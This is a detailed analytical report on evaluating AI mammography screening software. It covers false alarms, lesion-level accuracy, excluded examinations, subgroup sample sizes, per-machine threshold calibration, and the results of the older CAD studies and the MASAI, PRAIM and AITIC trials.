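Calcifications caused most of the false alarms, but they looked different from those in cancers. About three-quarters of the calcifications in the false alarms were amorphous (hazy, with no clear shape), compared with a quarter of those in the cancers. In about a quarter of the false alarms with calcifications, the specks were scattered throughout the breast, a pattern that appeared in none of the cancers. A developer could use these differences to retrain the software. Ignoring all amorphous calcifications would be dangerous, because ten of the 120 cancers had them.

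Earlier mammograms helped the reviewers dismiss the alarms. When they had earlier images to compare, they rated 56 of 60 examinations as normal. When they had none, they rated 35 of another 60 as normal, and the remaining 25 would have gone to a consensus meeting under Norwegian rules. Lunit's product did not use earlier mammograms, so it could not detect that a cluster of specks had stayed the same for years.

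The review probably makes false alarms look easier to dismiss than they are. It included only examinations that two radiologists had already judged normal, and the reviewers knew that none of the women had cancer. It also left out alarms that only one of the systems raised, so a buyer still needs an audit of the particular product.

False alarms are more common in some groups of women than in others. *Patient characteristics impact performance of AI algorithm* (2024), a US study of cancer-free tomosynthesis examinations by Nguyen, Ren and colleagues, found that false alarms were more likely in women with dense breasts, older women and Black women. Among women with earlier surgery or biopsy clips, Ambinder and colleagues found that those with false alarms were nearly four years older on average than those without, and less often White. But the table behind this comparison lists 202 false alarms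 after surgery, while the main results give 156, so the exact differences are doubtful.

Differences in error rates by age or race may partly reflect other characteristics of the patients. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports on a network that classified small regions of mammograms. False positives were about 1.9 and 2.5 times as likely in the two densest categories of breast. Race and age were no longer significant predictors once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Such adjustment helps a developer find the cause, but a clinic should also look at the unadjusted rates, because if older women have more false alarms, they face more unnecessary tests even if scars explain the difference.

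### Right breast, wrong place

Most studies measure only whether the system flagged a woman who has cancer, or the breast that contains it, so a mark on healthy tissue can count as a success. A stricter test also requires the mark to fall on the lesion.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of scoring. The study compared Lunit's software with 1,258 human readers, using 600 difficult cases that included 328 cancerous lesions. The cases came from PERFORMS, a quality-assurance scheme in which NHS staff read test sets and mark what they find.

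| | AI | Average human reader |
|---|---|---|
| AUC by breast | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| AUC by lesion | 0.929 | 0.851 |
| Sensitivity by breast | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Sensitivity by lesion | 87.5% | 83.2% |

Both the readers and the software did worse on the stricter test, and the readers' performance fell more. Lunit funded the study, although the researchers state that the company had no part in producing it. The scoring was lenient in one respect. In a breast with cancer, a mark on the tumour counted as a success no matter how many other marks the reader or the software had made in that breast.

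Location errors are much more common when the cancer is hard to see. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's system flagged 84 of the 336 women with interval cancers (25%). It marked the correct breast in 88.0% of the flagged cases but the exact lesion in only 58.1%, so it flagged and correctly located only about 15% of all the interval cancers. Some of the flags were probably accidental, because the system also flagged 5.7% of women without cancer. At that rate, it would have flagged about 19 of the 336 women even if none of their cancers had been visible.

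*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened when the same system's flags went to human arbitration. The human readers overruled 93 correct flags. The team knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases. Of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36, and had marked the cancer along with other areas in another 20. A misplaced mark gives the arbitrators little reason to agree to a recall, though a recall might still lead to a diagnosis if the assessment clinic examines the whole breast.

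The problem also appears in clinical use. Of the 18 interval cancers in the study by Ambinder and colleagues, Transpara had given ten at least an intermediate score but had marked the eventual cancer in only three. The version of Transpara in the study marks at most two findings per view. They suggest that the software may use both marks on scars and clips, leaving none for a cancer.

A buyer should ask for the average number of false marks and for sensitivity by lesion as well as by woman, with separate figures for interval cancers. The buyer should be especially careful with claims that AI would have caught a large share of interval cancers if those claims are based only on scores.

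### Examinations the system cannot read

Accuracy figures usually leave out the examinations that the software could not process. Warren and colleagues started with 50,000 women from two London screening centres and excluded 4,354 (8.7%) because of implants, a non-standard number of images, or images that staff had to repeat. Software may also reject images from machines it does not support.

Leaving these women out makes the saving in work look larger. Among the remaining 45,602, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human reads before arbitration, from 91,204 to 45,602. But each excluded woman still needs two human readers, which adds 8,708 reads to both totals:

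Reduction in reads = 1 − (45,602 + 8,708) ÷ (91,204 + 8,708) = 46%

Exclusions can affect sensitivity too. Suppose 100 women in a programme have cancer, the software can't read the examinations of nine of them, and it finds 80% of the other 91 cancers. The developer can correctly report a sensitivity of 80%, yet the software has found only about 73 of the 100 cancers. If human readers examine the other nine women's images, any cancers they find should count towards the service's sensitivity but not the software's. If nobody reads those images because of a technical fault, the cancers go unnoticed.

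In the London study, the excluded women did not differ significantly from the others in age, ethnicity, type of machine or screening outcome, so excluding them probably did little to distort the accuracy figures. Exclusions may distort the figures more elsewhere. Ambinder and colleagues had no AI result for about 10% of examinations, and Kelly and colleagues analysed only 9,266 of 10,878 in the silent-running phase of their study. A clinic can measure how often the software fails to return a result by sending it every examination from a few ordinary weeks and counting the failures by reason.

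Study teams also exclude women for reasons unrelated to the software. Kelly and colleagues left out women who had no later screen to confirm that they were free of cancer. They acknowledge that this may have removed women whose circumstances make it hard to attend screening regularly. These women are among those a fairness check most needs to include.

### How many cancers a subgroup needs

Even large screening studies can be too small to compare groups of women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that each group needs about 150 to 200 cancers found at screening to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. The usual confidence interval formula gives a similar range if the system finds 85% to 90% of the cancers, but about 380 cancers at the 54% sensitivity that they measured with long follow-up.

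They say 10,000 to 15,000 examinations are needed, but that seems too low. Their own services found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, so finding 150 to 200 cancers would take roughly 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. Finding that many cancers within a small group would take a much larger study. Women of mixed ethnicity made up about 2.4% of the London study, so a study of a similar population would need to include roughly 800,000 to a million women.

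The actual numbers are far smaller. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the mixed-ethnicity group had 21 cancers, and the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 points below the first reader's, a difference of one cancer. Warren and colleagues found that sensitivity on images from Siemens machines was 5.7 points lower with AI than with two human readers, a difference of two cancers out of 35. Neither result shows whether the system is fair or safe for these women.

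A finding of "no significant difference" in a small group is equally weak evidence. Ambinder and colleagues conclude that sensitivity was "preserved" in women with biopsy clips because the software flagged 18 of their 20 cancers (90%), close to the 151 of 164 (92%) in women with no record of procedures. With so few cancers, the difference would have been significant only if the software had missed at least five of the 20. If the software really misses 20% of cancers in women with clips and about 8% in the others, the study had only about a 37% chance of detecting the difference.

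The figures also include intermediate scores as flags. At that threshold, the software flagged nearly half of the cancer-free women with clips. When only the highest category counted as a flag, it found eight of the 20.

A larger study of a related group gives more reason for caution. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 new cancers in the opposite breast of women who had already had breast cancer, and the AI flagged only 59.7% of them. This doesn't directly contradict Ambinder and colleagues, because the women and the cancers were different, but the 20 cancers in their study are too few to settle the matter.

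*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* likewise found no significant difference by age, race or breast density, but it included only 202 patients, and its researchers call for larger studies. In the much larger VAIB study, however, Schurz and colleagues found that all three AI systems performed significantly better in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49.

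Testing many groups makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. Warren and colleagues compared 29 subgroups, 25 of which had fewer than 300 cancers. With that many comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, one or two would probably look different by chance alone. Researchers should name the most important groups before they see the results, and check any surprising difference on new data.

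A single screening service will rarely have enough cancers in its smaller groups, so several services that use the same version and similar machines may need to combine their results. They can also collect extra cancers from under-represented groups, as long as they report those results separately or weight them properly. Until these data exist, a clinic should plan for the lower limit of each group's interval. For the women with biopsy clips, that is a sensitivity of about 70% rather than the reported 90%.

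## Setting the threshold for each clinic and machine

A clinic that knows where a system fails must still choose the score at which the software flags a woman. Companies usually supply a threshold, but the same score can mean different things on different machines, or on the same machine before and after a software upgrade. In the studies below, a fixed threshold flagged nearly half of all women at one service and missed a third of the cancers on one type of machine at another.

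### How a threshold fails while the AUC holds

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new machine adds ten points to every woman's score, the women stay in the same order and the AUC does not change. But many normal examinations that used to score just below the threshold now score above it.

The earlier example of 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the scores of women with and without cancer form two bell curves of equal width, with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that gives 95% specificity then gives 80% sensitivity. If every score moves by half a standard deviation and the threshold stays where it was, the results are as follows:

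| Change in all scores | AUC | Cancers flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 48 of 60 | 497 |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 0.96 | 55 of 60 | about 1,250 |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.96 | 38 of 60 | about 160 |

Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores shifted would restore the original results. This would not work if the new machine also made cancers harder to tell from normal tissue, because the AUC would fall and every threshold would perform worse.

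Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested this on real mammograms. Several of them worked for Kheiron, which developed the commercial system Mia, but for this study they trained a simple network instead. They set its threshold on images from Hologic machines and ran it on images from three other manufacturers' machines. The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed each time. On IMS Giotto machines, the two added up to about 130% out of a possible 200%. After the team corrected the network's scores, the total rose to 165%.

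The correction rescales scores from the new machine until their distribution matches that of the old machine, and it doesn't require the women's diagnoses. If 6% of women scored 50 or more on the old machine and 6% score 38 or more on the new one, the correction converts a new score of 38 to 50. In tests, 250 examinations from the new machine were enough for a good correction, and many clinics could collect that number within days.

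The method assumes that the two groups of women have about the same share of cancers and that the AUC has not fallen. If the new clinic has more cancer, the correction removes the additional high scores as if they were a fault in the scale. It would also produce a normal-looking flag rate on a machine where the software can hardly detect cancer. A clinic can use the method for a quick first adjustment, but it still needs to test the adjusted system on women with known cancers to find out whether it works.

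### The warning from Scotland

In 2023, researchers in Aberdeen reported a test of Mia on 55,916 past screening examinations. The AUC was 0.95, but Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the company's preset threshold. All the images came from one model of machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. The company had calibrated Mia on several machines, including an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but not on the Dimensions.

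A new threshold based on local images lowered the AI's recall rate but exposed a second problem. On each of four machines, the rate jumped when the machine received a software upgrade from its manufacturer. Monthly rates rose from 8–13% to 24–39%. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in much the same range, so the service would not have noticed the problem from its ordinary statistics.

The researchers then used two thresholds on a scale of 0 to 1, 0.27 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.43 for those taken after it. On examinations not used to set the thresholds, Mia recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 91% of the cancers found at screening. The first reader recalled 5.4% and flagged 86%. Calibration had removed most of the excess recalls, but Mia's recall rate was still more than twice the reader's.

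*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study in which the same service ran Mia on live examinations. The team paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study. The company advised recalibrating before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team reused the thresholds from the earlier work. Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% before. The team suggests that natural variation or a machine upgrade before the study caused the increase. The move to a newer version of Mia could also have contributed. A screening service can pause upgrades for a seven-month study, but not indefinitely.

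### Google's system in the NHS

Kelly and colleagues did set local thresholds in advance, and their results show that this is not enough if the local images are old. The first phase of their study used past examinations of 115,973 women from five UK services, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. The team chose a separate threshold for each service using images of other women from that service. At the two London services, Google used 10,000 women from each for this purpose, according to Warren and colleagues. The team's rules favoured sensitivity, at the cost of more recalls. With 39 months of follow-up, the results were:

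| | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Women with cancer flagged, per 1,000 screened | 9.33 | 7.54 |

The AI flagged about 1,160 more women than the first reader did, and about 210 of the extra women had cancer or developed it during follow-up. Its sensitivity was significantly higher, and its specificity was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin of five percentage points.

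A five-point margin is generous for specificity. The first reader wrongly flagged 4.8% of women without cancer, so a system that wrongly flagged almost twice as many could still have passed. Kelly and colleagues call the margin stringent by the standards of earlier screening research. Warren and colleagues used the same margin in the companion study, but acknowledge that they could have used a smaller one for specificity. The actual difference was 0.9 points, or about 90 extra false alarms per 10,000 women.

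The comparison with the human reader also depended on whether a woman had been screened before. At first screens, the AI flagged 7.1% of women and the reader 11.8%. At repeat screens, the AI flagged more women than the reader did, with rates that work out at about 6.4% and 4.5%. Unlike the reader, the AI could not use a woman's earlier images. A clinic with an unusually large share of first screens could therefore have an acceptable overall flag rate even if the AI flagged far too many women at repeat screens.

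In the second phase, the team ran the system silently at 12 sites belonging to the two London services, between November 2023 and February 2024. Technically, it worked well. The AI typically finished reading within 18 minutes of the examination, while the first human read took place about two days later. But it flagged far more women than expected, and after about two weeks the team raised the threshold:

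| | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team aimed to keep the AI's rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the usual rate. Service 1 met the first target almost exactly. At Service 2, the AI's rate was still more than five points above the first reader's, so it needed at least one more adjustment, but the study ended after eight weeks.

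The unchanged AUC of 0.98, measured with the same short follow-up in both phases, is good evidence that the AI's ranking of examinations had not collapsed. But the 9,266 examinations in the second phase included only 73 cancers, all diagnosed within three months of the screen. With such short follow-up, a cancer that only the AI flagged would usually have counted as a false alarm. The study also can't show how many cancers the AI missed because of the higher threshold.

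Kelly and colleagues give several causes for the shift, including the eight years between the images used to set the thresholds and the live ones, and the services' introduction of newer machines. In the older data, the AI had flagged 6.3% of women on 77,840 examinations from the Lorad Selenia, but 10.9% on 4,692 from the Selenia Dimensions. The second rate is close to those at the start of the silent phase, so the change of machine may explain most of the excess, although the team does not break down the live results by machine. The Aberdeen researchers also had trouble with the Selenia Dimensions when using a different company's AI.

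The other causes probably mattered less. Human readers had become more specific, especially at service 2, which widens the gap between reader and AI but can't raise the AI's own flag rate. The share of women with cancer also differed between the two periods of silent running, but fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so this could hardly move the flag rate by several percentage points.

The thresholds also affect how much work the software saves, because every extra flag can add a case to arbitration. The same NHS programme estimated reader time from the older images, so its estimates would not hold at the flag rates first seen in the silent phase.

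### One programme, three machines

In a Swiss study published in August 2026, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues examined the effect of using one threshold for several machines in the same programme. They ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 past examinations from six sites in the canton of St. Gallen. The software gives each examination a score from 0 to 100. The data included 115 cancers found at screening and 15 interval cancers diagnosed within a year.

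The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. After the team adjusted for the women's age, breast density and other characteristics, Philips images still scored about ten points lower on average than the others. Cancers also scored lower on Philips machines, with a median of 28 compared with 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE.

The team first chose the best single threshold for all the images, which was 23, and then the best one for each machine:

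| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Women flagged at 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers flagged at 23 | 60 of 62 | 21 of 33 | 18 of 20 |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Women flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers flagged at that threshold | 58 of 62 | 25 of 33 | 18 of 20 |

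On Siemens machines, raising the threshold from 23 to 37 removed about 1,250 flags but left two more cancers unflagged. Lowering it to 16 on Philips machines added about 200 flags and flagged four more cancers. Across the programme, separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of screen-detected cancers flagged from 99 to 101.

The software still performed poorly on Philips images, even with a separate threshold for them. It missed eight of the 33 cancers that the radiologists had found, compared with six of 82 on the other machines. Counting only screen-detected cancers favours the radiologists, but equally so on all the machines. According to an executive at the company, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and Blum and colleagues suspect that the software was trained on too few Philips images. They also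 mention differences in image processing and positioning as possible causes. The product was licensed for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that the scores differed between them.

These figures may be too favourable, because the team had too few cancers to divide the data and so chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations. Even the good result on GE machines is based on 21 cancers, including one interval cancer, and the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 70% to 99%.

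The way the team chose the thresholds is also questionable for screening. They used the Youden index:

Youden index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The best threshold is defined as the one at which the index is highest, which gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same value as a percentage point of specificity, however many women each represents. On Philips machines there were 35 women with cancer and 5,729 without, so flagging one more cancer was worth up to about 163 more false alarms. With half as many cancers, it would be worth twice as many. A clinic would do better to start from the number of flags its staff can handle and the number of cancers it is prepared to miss. The programme had discussed the images of 6.3% of women at consensus conferences, and the software flagged twice as many women even with separate thresholds.

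A clinic also cannot predict from the make of its machine whether a threshold set on another machine will be too high or too low. In the Swiss data, the threshold that suited GE was too high for Philips. In the Swedish data of Schurz and colleagues, a threshold chosen on GE images was too low for Philips, and all three AI systems performed better on Philips than on GE. The effect depends on the combination of AI product, machine and machine software.

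Settings on a single machine may matter as well. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 28,278 American screening examinations, 324 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. The study tested the 11 best AI models from an international competition, separately and combined. When the X-ray exposure was one standard deviation higher, the combined model's specificity was 4.5 percentage points lower, while the radiologists' specificity did not change significantly. In the example of 10,000 women, this would add about 450 false alarms. When the breast was compressed more strongly, the radiologists' specificity was slightly lower, with no significant effect on the AI.

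These are associations in past data. Machines commonly use more exposure for thick or dense breasts, so part of the effect could come from breast thickness or density, although the researchers adjusted for several clinical factors. The models were also competition entries rather than current products. Still, a clinic that changes its exposure settings has reason to check the AI's flag rate afterwards.

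### Whether safe dismissal carries over to another place

The threshold matters most when the software clears examinations that no person will read. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tried to train a network for this use. During training, they repeatedly recalculated the threshold score below which the network could dismiss an examination, and penalised the network whenever a cancer scored below or just above it. They compared this network with one trained in the ordinary way.

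The team trained both networks on 11,913 examinations from the United States and Australia, then tested them on the Newfoundland screening data without further training. Instead of keeping the old threshold, they chose a new one using a fifth of the Newfoundland examinations and tested it on the rest, which included 119 cancers (or suspicious results, since studies of the Newfoundland data disagree on the label). The study therefore tests whether a network works in a new place with a locally chosen threshold, but not whether the old threshold would work there.

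The new network met a target of 98% sensitivity while dismissing 12.95% of examinations. The ordinary network did not meet it, although the two had almost the same AUC, 0.721 and 0.718. Both met a target of 95%, but the new network dismissed 19.9% of examinations and the ordinary one 13.6%. The researchers conclude that the AUC is a poor guide to how many examinations a system can safely dismiss, which is reasonable because dismissal depends only on the lowest-scoring cancers.

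However, the difference at the 98% target is weak evidence. The set used to choose the threshold had only about 30 cancers, and missing even one would have brought sensitivity below 98%, so the threshold had to be the score of the lowest-scoring cancer. To meet the target on the test set, a network could then miss at most two of 119 cancers. If 149 cancers are divided at random into groups of 30 and 119, a threshold chosen this way will meet the target only about 49% of the time, however good the network is, so one network passing and the other failing could easily be luck. The new method's better record on both collections is more convincing, although each comparison used only one random division of the data.

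Shafie and colleagues also calculate an upper limit for the share of dismissed women who have cancer, with 99% confidence. At the stricter target, the limit was 1.06%, which is consistent with one cancer among about 620 dismissed women. In the German programme, about 0.6% of all screened women had cancer, so a limit of 1.06% would not show that dismissed women there had a lower risk than average. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a clinic would need about 4,600 dismissed women with no cancer among them. If the software dismissed 13% of examinations, that would take more than 35,000 examinations with complete follow-up.

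### A procedure for a local threshold

The studies suggest the following steps for a clinic and its supplier:

1. List every machine by make, model and software version, and record the version of the AI. Confirm that the AI can read images from each one. In the Swiss study, one site's machine was incompatible with the software until September 2023, and the team had to exclude 4,256 examinations.

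2. Decide what the threshold must achieve before looking at any scores. Set a maximum flag rate, based on the capacity for arbitration and assessment, and a minimum sensitivity. Set a minimum flag rate too. The NHS team's limit of two points above the first reader guards only against too many flags. The Swiss Philips machines would very probably have passed it at the general threshold, with 5.0% of women flagged and 12 of 33 cancers missed.

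3. Collect two sets of local images for each machine. One should be a few hundred recent examinations, which show where the scores now lie even though the outcomes are unknown. The other should contain as many women with known cancers as possible, from the same machine and software version, with a random sample of women without cancer. Services with the same equipment and AI version can combine their cancers if one service has too few.

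4. Choose a threshold for each combination of machine and software on part of this collection, and test it on different women from the rest.

5. Run the system silently and compare its flag rate with the first reader's, separately for each machine and for first and repeat screens. The margin of error for a flag rate is roughly:

   Margin of error = 1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of examinations]

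At a flag rate of 6%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points with 250 examinations, 1.5 with 1,000 and 0.9 with 2,500. A busy service can therefore detect a large shift in the flag rate within two weeks. It can't check sensitivity this way, because 2,500 examinations would contain only about 20 cancers.

6. If the rate is outside the limits, find out what has changed before moving the threshold. Then run the old cancers through the system again at the new threshold to see which ones it would now miss.

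7. Repeat the silent run on new examinations. The data that prompted an adjustment can't show whether it worked, and service 2 in London shows that one adjustment may not be enough.

8. Go back to step 3 after any change to the machine, its software or the AI. Suppliers should give notice of upgrades, and the clinic needs routine monitoring to catch the changes that nobody announces.

Radiologists who can see the scores also need to know how they differ between machines. In the Swiss programme, a score of 28 was typical of a cancer on a Philips machine but fell below the threshold on a Siemens machine. Someone who reads images from both could easily dismiss a cancer on a Philips image because its score looked low. Rescaling the scores so that they mean the same on every machine would reduce this risk, as long as the ranking on each machine is sound.

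Some clinics will lack the data or staff to do all this alone. EDITH, a randomised trial in the NHS, may provide more evidence on particular combinations of AI product and mammography system. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists differences in accuracy between AI companies and between mammography systems among the questions it will study.

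No threshold will work if the software misses too many cancers on a machine even at the highest flag rate the clinic can handle. Lowering the threshold further only adds false alarms. Blum and colleagues accept that the clinic may then be right not to use the AI on that machine. It can keep two human readers for those examinations and use the software on its other machines, or ask the company to retrain the system and then test the new version from the beginning.

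## Measuring what AI changes in live screening

Even with a suitable threshold, past scans can't show what further tests would have found in women whom only the software flagged. They also can't show how the software's output would have changed radiologists' decisions, because the radiologists made those decisions without it. To find out, a screening service has to use the software live and compare the results with ordinary practice. American clinics adopted an earlier generation of software largely because of its results on test sets, and its results in live use were disappointing.

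### The record of older computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA first approved it for mammography in 1998. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms by 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

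In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 screening mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during that time. The table compares their results before and after.

| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 screens | 14.7 | 17.6 |
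| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity was statistically significant and would add about 300 false alarms in the earlier example of 10,000 women. The rise in sensitivity was not significant, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the study could not rule out a modest benefit. After the team adjusted for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

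The seven facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average, so their radiologists may still have been learning, but later studies make this a weaker explanation for the poor results. In a follow-up with 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, sensitivity did not change with CAD and specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%. The harm was much smaller than in the first study, but there was still no benefit to offset it.

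*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. All were taken after 2003, when radiologists had had time to get used to the software. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports no difference in sensitivity, specificity or the detection of invasive cancer. Radiologists using CAD did find more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may or may not become invasive. None of these studies was randomised, so differences between clinics could have hidden a small benefit, but they are unlikely to have hidden a large one.

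Older CAD programs searched for features their designers had specified, and often marked several harmless spots on a normal examination. Current systems learn from large collections of labelled mammograms. They also score the whole examination, so a service can use the score to decide how many people should read it.

These are reasons to expect better results, but good test results alone are no more conclusive now than they were in 1998. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which AI had a higher AUC than radiologists (0.87 against 0.81) in reading tests on digital mammograms. But on consecutive screening examinations, AI performed only about as well as radiologists had in their original decisions.

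### MASAI and the 12% headline

The Swedish MASAI trial provides the strongest live evidence so far because it was randomized. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over the next two years.

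| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers outside the least aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group of a breast cancer screening trial, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The same article reports "a 12% reduction in the rate of interval cancers", based on rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. But the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, including no difference. The rates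 correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 41% of the time.

The trial does show non-inferiority. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval therefore had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. This result is useful to a service that wants to cut its reading by almost half without missing many more cancers. But 1.18 is only just below the limit, and a service has to decide whether it can accept a possible 18% increase, which would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

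Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would have to be far larger, with about 590,000 women in each group, to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true reduction were 12%.

The Independent's *AI could transform breast cancer screening after landmark trial* gives 16% fewer invasive, 21% fewer large and 27% fewer aggressive cancers with AI. These percentages match the last three rows of the table, which count only interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues present the counts as descriptive. All three differences favour AI, but none is statistically significant by a simple comparison.

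The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and similar across age groups and levels of breast density. It is the trial's clearest evidence that AI found more cancers, but the size of the gain depends partly on how many of the additional cancers would ever have caused harm.

### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

The German study by Eisemann and colleagues, known as PRAIM, was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, and the team analysed 461,818 of them. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to use the AI company's viewer or their usual software. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the AI viewer. In more than half of the AI-supported examinations, only one did.

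This freedom caused a problem the researchers had not expected. The list of waiting examinations already showed which ones the AI considered normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together. The AI group therefore had a higher share of examinations tagged normal (59.4%, against 53.3% in the comparison group), which would make AI-supported reading appear to find fewer cancers than it really did.

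The team abandoned its original analysis and used a method called overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability *e* that it would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They then weighted the examinations as follows:

Weight in the AI group = 1 − *e*

Weight in the comparison group = *e*

Suppose a pair of radiologists uses AI for 90 of 100 normal-tagged examinations. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten a weight of 0.9, so each set has a total weight of 9. The comparison is then between similar examinations read by the same people. Radiologists who almost always or almost never used AI have little influence on the result.

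The adjustment changed the results considerably:

| | With AI, unadjusted | Without AI, unadjusted | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate was slightly lower but non-inferior. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 16% higher with AI. The surplus of easy examinations can't explain that increase, because easy examinations lead to fewer recalls. A more likely explanation is that the radiologists who used AI most also tended to recall more women. That is a good reason to adjust for differences between the radiologists, but the favourable recall result then depends heavily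 on the statistical model.

Eisemann and colleagues found that adding age, breast density and screening round to the model made no difference to the detection result. They also ran the analysis with a placebo in place of AI, where the correct answer was no effect, and got a difference of 0.8%. They take this as a sign that no bias remained, but the interval around the placebo result ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check could have missed a bias equal to half the reported gain. The weighting also cannot correct for anything a radiologist noticed in an image before choosing the viewer, unless the AI's tag reflected it too.

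Another figure supports the gain without relying on the weights. In 204 women with cancer, a radiologist first judged the examination unsuspicious, then changed that decision after an alert from the software. This is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. The researchers write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, which may be a little too strong because the other radiologist could have caught some of them. Several of the study's authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

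### AITIC and examinations that only the software reads

The Spanish trial AITIC tested an arrangement in which the software clears low-risk examinations by itself and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024.

The trial team read every examination with both standard double reading and the AI strategy, then compared the results for the same women. Because every woman had a human reader, this paired design protects those whose cancers the software misses. It also removes differences between groups of women, so a smaller trial can give a fairly precise answer.

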